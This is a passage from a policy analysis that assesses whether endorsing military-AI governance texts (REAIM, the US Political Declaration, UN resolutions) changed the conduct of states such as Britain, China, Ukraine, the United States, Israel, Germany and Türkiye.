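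JSP 936 is the best evidence of implementation for any of the three countries, because it gives officials instructions and covers much of what the endorsers would recommend in A Coruña fifteen months later. But the ministry issued it to put the 2022 principles into practice, and would have needed such a directive without any summit. British officials may also have helped to shape the REAIM recommendations around rules they already had. The text therefore probably resembles British doctrine more because Britain endorsed what it was already doing than because endorsement changed its behaviour.

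British purchases have followed military need. In 2025 the government announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which is due to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027 and use AI to speed up strike decisions. JSP 936 applies to the project, so one would look for the influence of responsible-use rules in its contracts. The public announcements emphasise speed and lethality and contain little about the conditions suppliers must meet.

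In the Netherlands, too, the policy came before the summit. The government accepted the idea of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons after an advisory report in 2015, and took further advice in 2021. In the autumn of 2022 its army tested four armed tracked robots in Lithuania, with soldiers operating them remotely. The defence ministry's strategy for data science and AI covers 2023 to 2027, so its preparation overlapped with the summit. In October 2025 the Netherlands signed a letter of intent to join an American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets. Nothing in the REAIM texts discourages that. Brekelmans told Reuters that the speed of Russian and Chinese development makes both building AI and using it responsibly more urgent.

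In the 2000s, South Korea's armed forces tested sentry guns that could detect intruders on the border with North Korea. Two weeks after the first summit, the defence ministry published Defence Innovation 4.0, a plan that put AI and uncrewed systems at the centre of its future forces. The government had been preparing the plan since 2022, mainly because of North Korea and a shrinking number of young men to conscript. A defence AI centre opened in April 2024. During the Seoul summit, Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the hotel lobby. The foreign ministry says that at the summit the companies also deepened their understanding of its responsible use.

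In December 2024, three months after South Korea hosted the summit, its parliament passed a general AI law that does not apply to systems used solely for defence or national security. The EU's AI Act, which binds the Netherlands, has a similar exemption. Governments that support responsible military AI at summits have so far preferred to leave the details to their defence ministries.

### China stopped endorsing

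China is a useful test case because it went from endorsing to refusing within nineteen months. If its endorsement meant something, one would expect its behaviour, or at least its stated policy, to change.

China's stated policy hardly changed. In December 2021 it had published a paper on regulating the military use of AI, which asked states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It has repeated those positions since. At the first summit it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters, and in 2025 it voted for the UN resolution on military AI that the REAIM hosts sponsored. It supported a new UN process at talks in Geneva in June 2026, according to Just Security.

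In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul text, whose most specific principle was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Xi Jinping agreed to that principle with President Joe Biden. A list of endorsers would have shown China as outside the norm when it had just accepted the norm's most important application, in a bilateral statement with the government whose acceptance mattered most to China.

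Chinese purchases are harder to follow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 2020 contracts that the Chinese armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025 its researchers examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, a period that includes both China's endorsement and its refusal. The two studies used different methods, and neither was designed to compare purchases before and after the Seoul summit. Reuters found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek had begun to appear in military tenders, but the new model's strong performance and low cost are enough to explain that.

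Public evidence shows no change in China's conduct after it stopped endorsing the summit documents, though most of its doctrine is secret and a change could have gone unnoticed. If leaving did not change its conduct, there is little reason to think joining did. China accounted for 12 percentage points of the first summit endorsers' share of world military spending, but its endorsement probably brought very little restraint, so weighted counts call for caution, as raw counts do.

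### Ukraine under the pressure of war

Ukraine did not attend the first summit, according to TechSpot, but it endorsed the texts from Seoul and A Coruña while fighting a war in which both sides rely on drones. Operators steer most of these by radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Ukrainian companies have therefore developed software that steers the drone without a signal for the last few hundred metres, following a target the operator has picked on the screen.

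Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under an American contract. In January 2026, two weeks before the A Coruña summit, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies access to battlefield data to train their own models.

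None of this breaks the promises Ukraine made in Seoul or A Coruña. A person still chooses the target when the software only guides the final approach, and the endorsers in A Coruña agreed that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, which surely includes jamming. Some developers describe drones that can find their own targets, and outsiders cannot tell how often units use them that way. Even that use might be consistent with the text, which does not define how much human judgement is enough.

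The war in Ukraine conflicts with the text most over testing. Under the text, endorsers are to certify systems where appropriate and use them only in ways they have tested. Ukraine has shortened its approval process so that new drones reach the front quickly, and it uses the front to test them. A Ukrainian official could reasonably answer that months of trials would lead to more deaths than a faulty drone would, and that the text allows for requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks".

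Endorsing REAIM constrains a state less than joining the Mine Ban Treaty does. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty because the treaty forbade a weapon its army wanted, but it has had no need to suspend its endorsement of REAIM. Ukraine has also been cautious about texts that might lead to a ban. In 2024, a few months after endorsing the Blueprint for Action, it did not join the majority that voted for new talks on autonomous weapons.

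### What the summits built

The best defence of REAIM is that it drew governments into the debate on military AI, regardless of how many endorsed its documents or whether doctrine had changed by early 2026. When the series began, most governments had no policy on military AI and few officials who knew the subject. UNIDIR (2026) credits the summits with building global momentum, especially the regional consultations of 2024 and 2025, which it says made an international debate relevant to individual countries and regions. In A Coruña, UNIDIR published a report on those discussions, with data on the assurances governments want most when they buy different kinds of military AI. UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies, on which Microsoft and Hitachi America had collaborated.

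UNIDIR advised all three host governments, so it is partly assessing its own work, and guidelines that companies may ignore are modest evidence. Its claim about the regions is more persuasive because Kenya's record supports it. Kenya did not endorse the text in The Hague, but it then hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, co-hosted the Seoul summit, joined the group of countries behind the first UN resolution on military AI, and endorsed the A Coruña text. Kenya went from having no part in the process to helping run it, but this change adds only one name to the signatory count.

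The summits also led to a UN process. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions of 2024 and 2025, and the second set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS points out that the same governments were behind both efforts, so the UN track did not draw support away from the summits. Just Security reports that most states in Geneva wanted a new, universal UN process. Without the summits, that demand would probably have come later, since before 2023 governments had mainly discussed autonomous weapons.

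A UN process may also make the summits less necessary. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in A Coruña that REAIM had reached an inflection point. Russia, which attended the Geneva talks, called the REAIM series "destructive" and an attempt by a small group to impose ready-made solutions. The United States stayed away from Geneva, but Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. American officials may therefore find it easiest to return to the subject in a smaller forum that includes companies.

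After the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth. In Geneva, Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS suggests that future summits should stop producing outcome documents and work on carrying out the existing ones. Just Security suggests using the Nairobi summit to give countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology.

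Kenya could do both without negotiating a new text. The 45 governments on the Spanish list have agreed to encourage the naming of a national focal point and to promote testing requirements in doctrine and procurement. Before April, Kenya could ask each government for the name of its focal point, its testing rule and the date the rule took effect. The dates would show which governments adopted their rules after endorsing and which, like Britain, already had them.

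## The US Political Declaration on military AI and American practice

The US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, the last day of the summit in The Hague. The United States wrote the declaration, endorsed it and recruited the other endorsers, but then lost interest in it. It has remained an endorser through a change of administration, a new military AI strategy and a war. Comparing American practice before and after these changes avoids the differences between countries that complicate the other cases.

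At first, no other government publicly joined the declaration. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the first draft as essentially restating principles from existing US policy. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that the State Department then revised the text and dropped a reference to AI in nuclear command and control, because some governments thought it legitimised nuclear weapons. That clause was the most demanding one for nuclear powers.

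The total then rose quickly. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Twelve days later the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named 45 governments besides the United States. Palayer and Bruun, citing the State Department's list, give a total of 58 endorsers by the end of 2024. More than half of the early endorsers were European, but they also included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. China, Russia and India had not endorsed the declaration.

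### Rules the Pentagon already had

The endorsers agreed that ten measures should apply to all "military AI capabilities". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on the declaration, includes not only weapons in that phrase but also decision-support systems, intelligence analysis, payroll and recruiting. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and the commentary was openly written to promote it. The commentary also traces several of the measures to existing Pentagon rules.

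The declaration drew mainly on two Pentagon policies. The Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. It issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department published the declaration.

| Measure in the declaration | Earlier American rule |
|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement responsible AI principles | AI Ethical Principles |
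| B. Legal reviews, and considering how AI could protect civilians | Directive 2311.01 on the law of war (2020), for the legal part |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
| D. Steps to minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" principle, in almost the same words |
| E. Appropriate care by personnel | "Responsible" principle |
| F. Methods and data that defence personnel can audit | "Traceable" principle |
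| G. Training, including against over-trusting the machine | Operator training under Directive 3000.09, for weapons |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" principle |
| I. Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | "Reliable" principle and Directive 3000.09 |
| J. Ability to detect failures and switch a system off | "Governable" principle |

The declaration was shallow for the United States, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. American officials invited other governments to adopt rules that the US armed forces already had. That is a reasonable way to spread a norm, but it means American compliance in 2023 and 2024 cannot count as an effect of the declaration.

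### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of the earlier rules. Its standard, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans weapons that fire without a human decision nor requires a "human in the loop", though people often describe it in these ways, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

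1. Officials check whether the directive covers the system at all. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and anything that is not a weapon.
2. They decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.
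3. They check for exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review. So do supervised systems that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by striking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Officials must document that an exemption applies.
4. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify seven points. For example, the weapon must stop or ask its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, there must be a plan for realistic testing, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.
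5. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the same officials approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By now the developers must have demonstrated what they promised in step 4, and the lawyers must have finished their review.
6. If the officials refuse, the project stops. If engineers later make substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment, it goes back to step 4.

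Under these definitions, drones like those Ukraine buys, which steer themselves for the last few hundred metres towards a vehicle the operator has picked, are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model does need senior review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a significant loophole, carried over from the 2012 version of the policy. The waiver does not apply to a separate requirement that the armed services have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify.

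Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict the senior review is in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that was both highly autonomous and potentially lethal, or the review had put people off proposing one. An expert quoted in the same article thought the 2023 version gave programme managers a green light, because it told them what criteria they would have to meet. The directive was written to govern the development of autonomous weapons, so its existence is not evidence that the United States was holding back from them.

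### What the declaration added

The declaration added a few things for the United States. The directive applies only to weapons, whereas the declaration also covers software that recommends targets to a human commander. The Ethical Principles already covered such software, but the declaration's measure G specifically mentions the risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without thinking. The endorsers also promised to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they were implementing it. The United States had not committed to giving other governments such information before 2023.

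The declaration could have mattered much more for governments without rules of their own. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) notes that general-purpose AI models have lowered the barrier to military AI for countries with smaller economies, which could not afford to build military models themselves. These governments are the most likely to acquire the technology before writing a policy for it. Many of the European endorsers, by contrast, belong to NATO, which had adopted its own principles in 2021. Steene and Jenks describe NATO's principle on bias as very similar to the declaration's.

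The State Department and the Pentagon tried to turn endorsements into practice, and in March 2024 they held a first plenary at the University of Maryland. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 endorsing governments, including the United States, and 14 observers attended. Eight of the 54 governments that had endorsed by then did not attend. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, puts attendance at 161 people, some of them online. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the point was state practice.

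The participants formed three working groups: one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. These groups were closer to implementation than anything the REAIM summits had produced by then. An official from a small defence ministry could have learned from the Pentagon how to write a test plan or run a legal review. But the groups had existed for only about ten months when the administration changed, and no endorser has publicly credited them with a new national rule.

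### After January 2025

According to Just Security, work on the declaration was suspended when Trump returned to office, despite considerable support among like-minded states. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the new administration "torpedoed" the American effort. Suspending the work did not withdraw the US endorsement, so the United States still counts as one of the 58. Weighting the list by military spending would not reveal the change either.

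The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, claimed that the country continued to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI, but rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern the technology. By its own account, Washington accepts the standard but refuses outside supervision of it. This position also lay behind the American vote against that year's resolution on military AI. Changes to the domestic rules in the table help show whether the United States has kept to the standard.

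The clearest evidence is the AI strategy memo that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 9 January 2026. In it, he set out to make the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, an "AI-first" force, and told its leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Several of the memo's orders bear directly on the Declaration's ten measures.

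Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any non-statutory requirement. Suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, which is to be a primary criterion for buying them. Under Measure I, states should test systems rigorously throughout their lives. A month may be enough to test a model that drafts emails but would be very little for one that helps plan strikes, and the memo does not distinguish between them.

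The memo also gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead. These posts only superficially resemble the focal points that the REAIM endorsers recommended a month later, because the American posts exist to speed up adoption. Hegseth also ordered a review of funding for exercises that do not meaningfully use AI.

The passage of Hegseth's memo headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" deals only with ideological tuning of models and suppliers' limits on use. Some accounts overstate the memo's reach, including Defense One (2026), which listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. Hegseth did not cancel the Ethical Principles or mention Directive 3000.09, but he ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which could affect both.

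Competition with China shaped the strategies of both administrations, as Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) points out, so it does not explain the change by itself. The Biden administration thought shared rules would help the United States lead, whereas its successor thinks they mainly slow the country down.

### Testers, lawyers and civilian protection

Rules on testing and law depend on the people who apply them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and approves test plans for the largest programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46, though its duties under the directive stayed the same. He said the office duplicated the services' own testing and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

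Hegseth had already replaced the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. In March, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its office for reducing civilian harm and a related training and research centre that Congress had established. Both had studied why strikes killed civilians and how to prevent it. Under Measure B, governments should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, and these offices were the best placed to do so.

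These cuts weakened the United States' ability to carry out the declaration, although none was aimed at AI and the people who ordered them probably did not have the declaration in mind.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The change in policy is easiest to see in contracts. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, treats the changes as requirements that contractors now have to plan for.

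Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused those terms. It had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic insisted on keeping its contract's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not be able to decide how the armed forces operate.

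On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government may insist on "any lawful use".

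OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same week, accepting use for all lawful purposes. The contract language it published bars the armed forces from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The strength of this limit depends on that policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control of every attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the terms.

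The declaration is of little help in judging this dispute. It allows fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than any it contains. Under measure H, uses should be explicit and well-defined, and "any lawful use" hardly defines a use at all. But a contract only settles what a customer may do with a product. If officials define each system's purpose before they field it, the broad contract would be consistent with measure H.

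Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, see the plan to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks as a shift in who makes decisions. The Anthropic dispute partly supports this view. For a few months, a company's terms of use placed more specific limits on the American armed forces than a declaration with 58 endorsers did, and the government fought much harder to remove those terms than it ever had to fight over the declaration.

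### Maven and the strike on Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage automatically. Palantir, an American software company, has since built a system for it that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, flags possible targets, and helps staff match them with weapons. The Pentagon signed a contract for the system worth up to $480 million in May 2024, under Biden, as the declaration's working groups were starting. It raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, under Trump.

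Maven recommends targets and people approve them, so it is not an autonomous weapon and does not need senior review under Directive 3000.09. But the declaration clearly covers it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after the break with Anthropic. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and planners prepare target lists long before a war, so this average does not mean that anyone spent only 86 seconds on a target. But at that pace, there would have been little time to check any target that was not already on the lists.

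One of the first strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had relied on old data about the site, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

It has not been established that AI caused the mistake. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence would also have misled planners working without AI, and ignored warnings would be a failure of command. Only over-reliance on AI is the automation bias that endorsers of measure G promised to guard against. It is also the hardest explanation to prove, because someone would have to show what the software recommended and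 how the people who saw it responded.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, 2026). Both companies have an interest in giving these answers, but Amodei's may be accurate, since a supplier does not necessarily see how a classified customer uses its model.

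Even full compliance with the declaration would not have settled the matter publicly. Under Measure F, defence personnel should be able to audit the systems, but Steene and Jenks note that it does not give outsiders this right. Governments also promise to release "appropriate information", but only about their implementation in general, and each government decides what is appropriate. No plenary was meeting at which other endorsers could have asked what had gone wrong in Minab.

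### Israel's endorsement

Israel has endorsed the declaration, though it was not among the endorsing states that the State Department announced in November 2023. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the government wrote that it had "recently endorsed" the text and looked forward to joining future meetings, although the United States had stopped organising them by then.

Israel's submission restates the measures on legal reviews, appropriate care and oversight by senior officials, and omits those on testing, training, auditing, bias and switching off a faulty system. Israel presented its list as some of the more basic shared principles, so the omissions do not mean it rejects the other measures. But the omitted measures include those most relevant to the accusations against its forces in Gaza.

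In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, the site Local Call and *The Guardian* published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

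The Israeli military denied this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. The military has openly described using another system, the Gospel, to produce targets faster, so the disagreement is mostly about how carefully people check what the software suggests.

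If the officers are right, a 20-second check is very hard to reconcile with measure G, which says users should understand a system well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias. If the military is right, its written procedure meets the measure. Six anonymous witnesses who agree with each other are serious evidence, but outsiders have no logs or records to check their account against.

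The officers were mainly describing the first weeks of the war, in October and November 2023, before Israel endorsed the declaration, so their testimony cannot show that Israel broke a promise. It does show that the United States accepted the endorsement of a government facing detailed and unresolved allegations on the declaration's own subject. The declaration has no entry test and no procedure for another endorser to ask Israel for an explanation, like the one Thailand used against Cambodia under the Mine Ban Treaty. Israel's endorsement raised the count by one, but a count weighted for relevance would have risen by more because Israel has unusually wide experience of military AI.

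### What still binds American commanders

The best reply to this is that other rules, not the declaration, restrained American forces. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration did not add to or change any endorser's legal obligations, so suspending work on it removed none. The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever the State Department does. Directive 3000.09 also requires them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing, certification and approval, and to get specific approval before modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

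The directive also seems to have outlasted the change of administration. It was in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI cited it by date in its published contract terms. Congress has made it harder to change quietly. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The following year's act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

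This argument is strong for autonomous weapons but weaker for other military AI. The directive does not apply to software that only recommends targets, which is the kind described in the reports from Iran and Gaza. The Ethical Principles and the general law of armed conflict govern American use of that software. Hegseth has told officials to reconcile the principles with his memo, and the law requires care in choosing targets but does not specify how long an officer should spend checking a machine's suggestion. The directive's senior review rests on policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board appears able to waive it, which would add to the older waiver for urgent need.

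Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, suggests in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits could take over the declaration's work of helping other governments build their own safeguards. This would preserve the most useful part of the declaration for its smaller endorsers, but it would not change American practice, since the United States did not endorse the summits' latest text.

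## UN votes on military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, whereas governments choose whether to attend a REAIM summit or endorse the American declaration. When members disagree about a text, the UN records how each one voted. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons, on AI in the military domain generally, and on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. A draft goes to the First Committee in October or November and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The last row of the table is a vote on civilian AI in a different committee.

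| Subject | Vote | Yes–no–abstained | Members not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | 16 |
| | Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | 26 |
| | Committee, November 2024 | 161–3–13 | 16 |
| | Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | 9 |
| | Committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | 24 |
| | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | 16 |
| | Committee, autumn 2026 | 163 in favour | – |
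| Military AI | Committee, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | 20 |
| | Assembly, 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | 27 |
| | Committee, November 2025 | 163–5–5 | 20 |
| | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | 16 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | 22 |
| Civilian AI governance | Second Committee, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | 10 |

The first committee result is from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The 2025 committee totals are from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. The 2026 figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

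### How attendance changes the totals

The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, the first on the subject, lost twelve yes votes between the committee and the full Assembly, ten of them because of absences. The Assembly held that vote on 22 December 2023 and its vote on military AI on 24 December 2024. These two votes have the most absences in the table, 26 and 27. Many small states have only a handful of diplomats in New York, and some had presumably gone home for the holidays. A member that falls two years behind on its UN dues can also lose its vote.

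In 2024 the number of yes votes rose instead, from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly, because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. But abstentions rose too, so the share of voting states in favour slipped from 91.0 to 90.2 percent. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called 166 a record, though it was only two more than the committee total a year earlier.

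Between 2023 and 2024, support for the autonomous weapons texts fell by three votes in committee but rose by fourteen in the Assembly, so a person could show either a decline or an increase by choosing which series to cite. Comparing a committee vote from one year with an Assembly vote from another is even more misleading, because different sets of states take part in the two votes.

Some absences are deliberate. On the morning of 1 December 2025, 177 members voted on military AI and 171 on nuclear command, so at least six that voted on the first did not vote on the second. Lobbying also affects turnout. In IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a campaigner from the doctors' movement against nuclear weapons recalls how activists prepared for a First Committee vote in 2016 by dividing the world's countries among themselves and asking the delegates on their lists for meetings.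 There is nothing improper about that, but some of the resulting votes reflect a delegate's being persuaded more than a government's decision.

The vote total for a whole resolution also doesn't show disagreement about its parts. In 2025 the Assembly voted separately on several paragraphs of the autonomous weapons text. The least popular operative paragraph received 138 yes votes, 5 no votes and 14 abstentions, twice as many abstentions as the whole text received.

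### What the yes votes led to

In 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly to hold talks on autonomous weapons in New York. The talks took place in May 2025 and 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). At most 58 percent of the states that voted for the talks therefore sent someone, although most already had diplomats in the city. The next resolution did not call for another round, but encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying a place or date. Stop Killer Robots called it a modest approach.

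The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced the text called the exchanges its main new element, named 63 co-sponsors and said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. Under the resolution, the UN's disarmament office was to summarise the exchanges for the Assembly that autumn. The United States stayed away, but governments without a seat at smaller meetings could use the exchanges to state their views on military AI. A government could vote for the exchanges and attend them without changing any of its domestic rules.

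### Nuclear command: a low count for an accepted principle

The nuclear command resolution received the weakest support of the three military texts, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted no, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote yes. The operative text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are gone, a much stronger verb than those in the other AI resolutions.

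Britain, France, the United States and China had already accepted the principle of human control in their statements of 2022 and 2024. The vote count therefore understates how far these four of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted the norm, though outsiders cannot check whether they keep the promise. The resolution covers whole command and communications systems, not only the decision to fire. These governments may also have objected to a majority without nuclear weapons making demands about their arsenals, or to the reference to eliminating them.

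Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, at their conference in New York, the 75 states that have ratified the nuclear ban treaty repeated the request to keep nuclear weapons under human control. No nuclear power attended. Of the three statements, one has the backing of 118 governments, one of 75, and one of only the handful that have nuclear weapons.

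### Votes beside purchases

Germany voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Germany and France have argued for banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders for attack drones from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, worth roughly half a billion euros in total. Helsing says that software on its HX-2 drone can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it without a radio link, and that a person stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions.

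A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. An HX-2 with a person in the loop is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but with a person on the loop it probably is. Whether Germany has bought autonomous weapons therefore depends on the HX-2's settings and German commanders' orders, which voting records don't show. The purchase does not contradict Germany's votes, because the resolutions contain no rule that it could break.

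Türkiye abstained on all three texts. STM, a Turkish defence company with close ties to the government, makes the Kargu, a small quadcopter that explodes on impact. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used the Kargu-2 in 2020 to pursue retreating fighters. The panel wrote that the weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. STM replied that an operator has to decide on each attack. The panel did not establish that a Kargu had chosen and killed anyone by itself, which remains an open question. Türkiye has continued to make and export the weapon. Its abstentions are a fair indication that it did not want the subject to move towards a ban.

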